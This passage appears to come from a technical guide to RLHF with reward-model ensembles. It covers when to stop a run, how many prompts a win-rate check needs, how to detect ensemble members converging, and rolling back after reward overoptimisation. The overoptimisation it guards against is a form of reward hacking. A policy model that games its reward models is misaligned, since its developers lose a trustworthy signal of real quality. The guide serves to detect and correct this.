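| Rises | Flat or falling | Small | Stop the run and label the highest-scoring responses |
| Flat | Flat | Any | End the run, or improve the reward models before trying again |

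The check needs enough prompts to distinguish a flat result from a small gain. If judges compare the new policy with the old one on 200 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a true win rate of 53 per cent is hard to tell from 50. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.1 points. When labels are scarce, the developer can compare the policy with one from several rounds earlier, because small gains will have added up.

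The developer can detect collapse earlier by keeping a fixed set of unusual responses that never receive labels and measuring the spread of the members' scores on them after every refit, with the scores on a common scale. Some decline is normal when new labels cover similar features. If the spread falls even on responses unlike anything labelled, the members are becoming too similar and need stronger anchors or a reset before the policy trains further.

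After stopping training, the developer should return to the last policy that improved on the outside check. Wolf and colleagues found that policies often failed to recover from early overoptimisation when the next round continued from them. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable, but it limited how far the policy could improve. The developer then labels the suspicious responses, refits the ensemble and checks that it now gives them lower scores before resuming training from the earlier policy. If the ensemble still rates them highly, another round with it will probably reinforce the same error.
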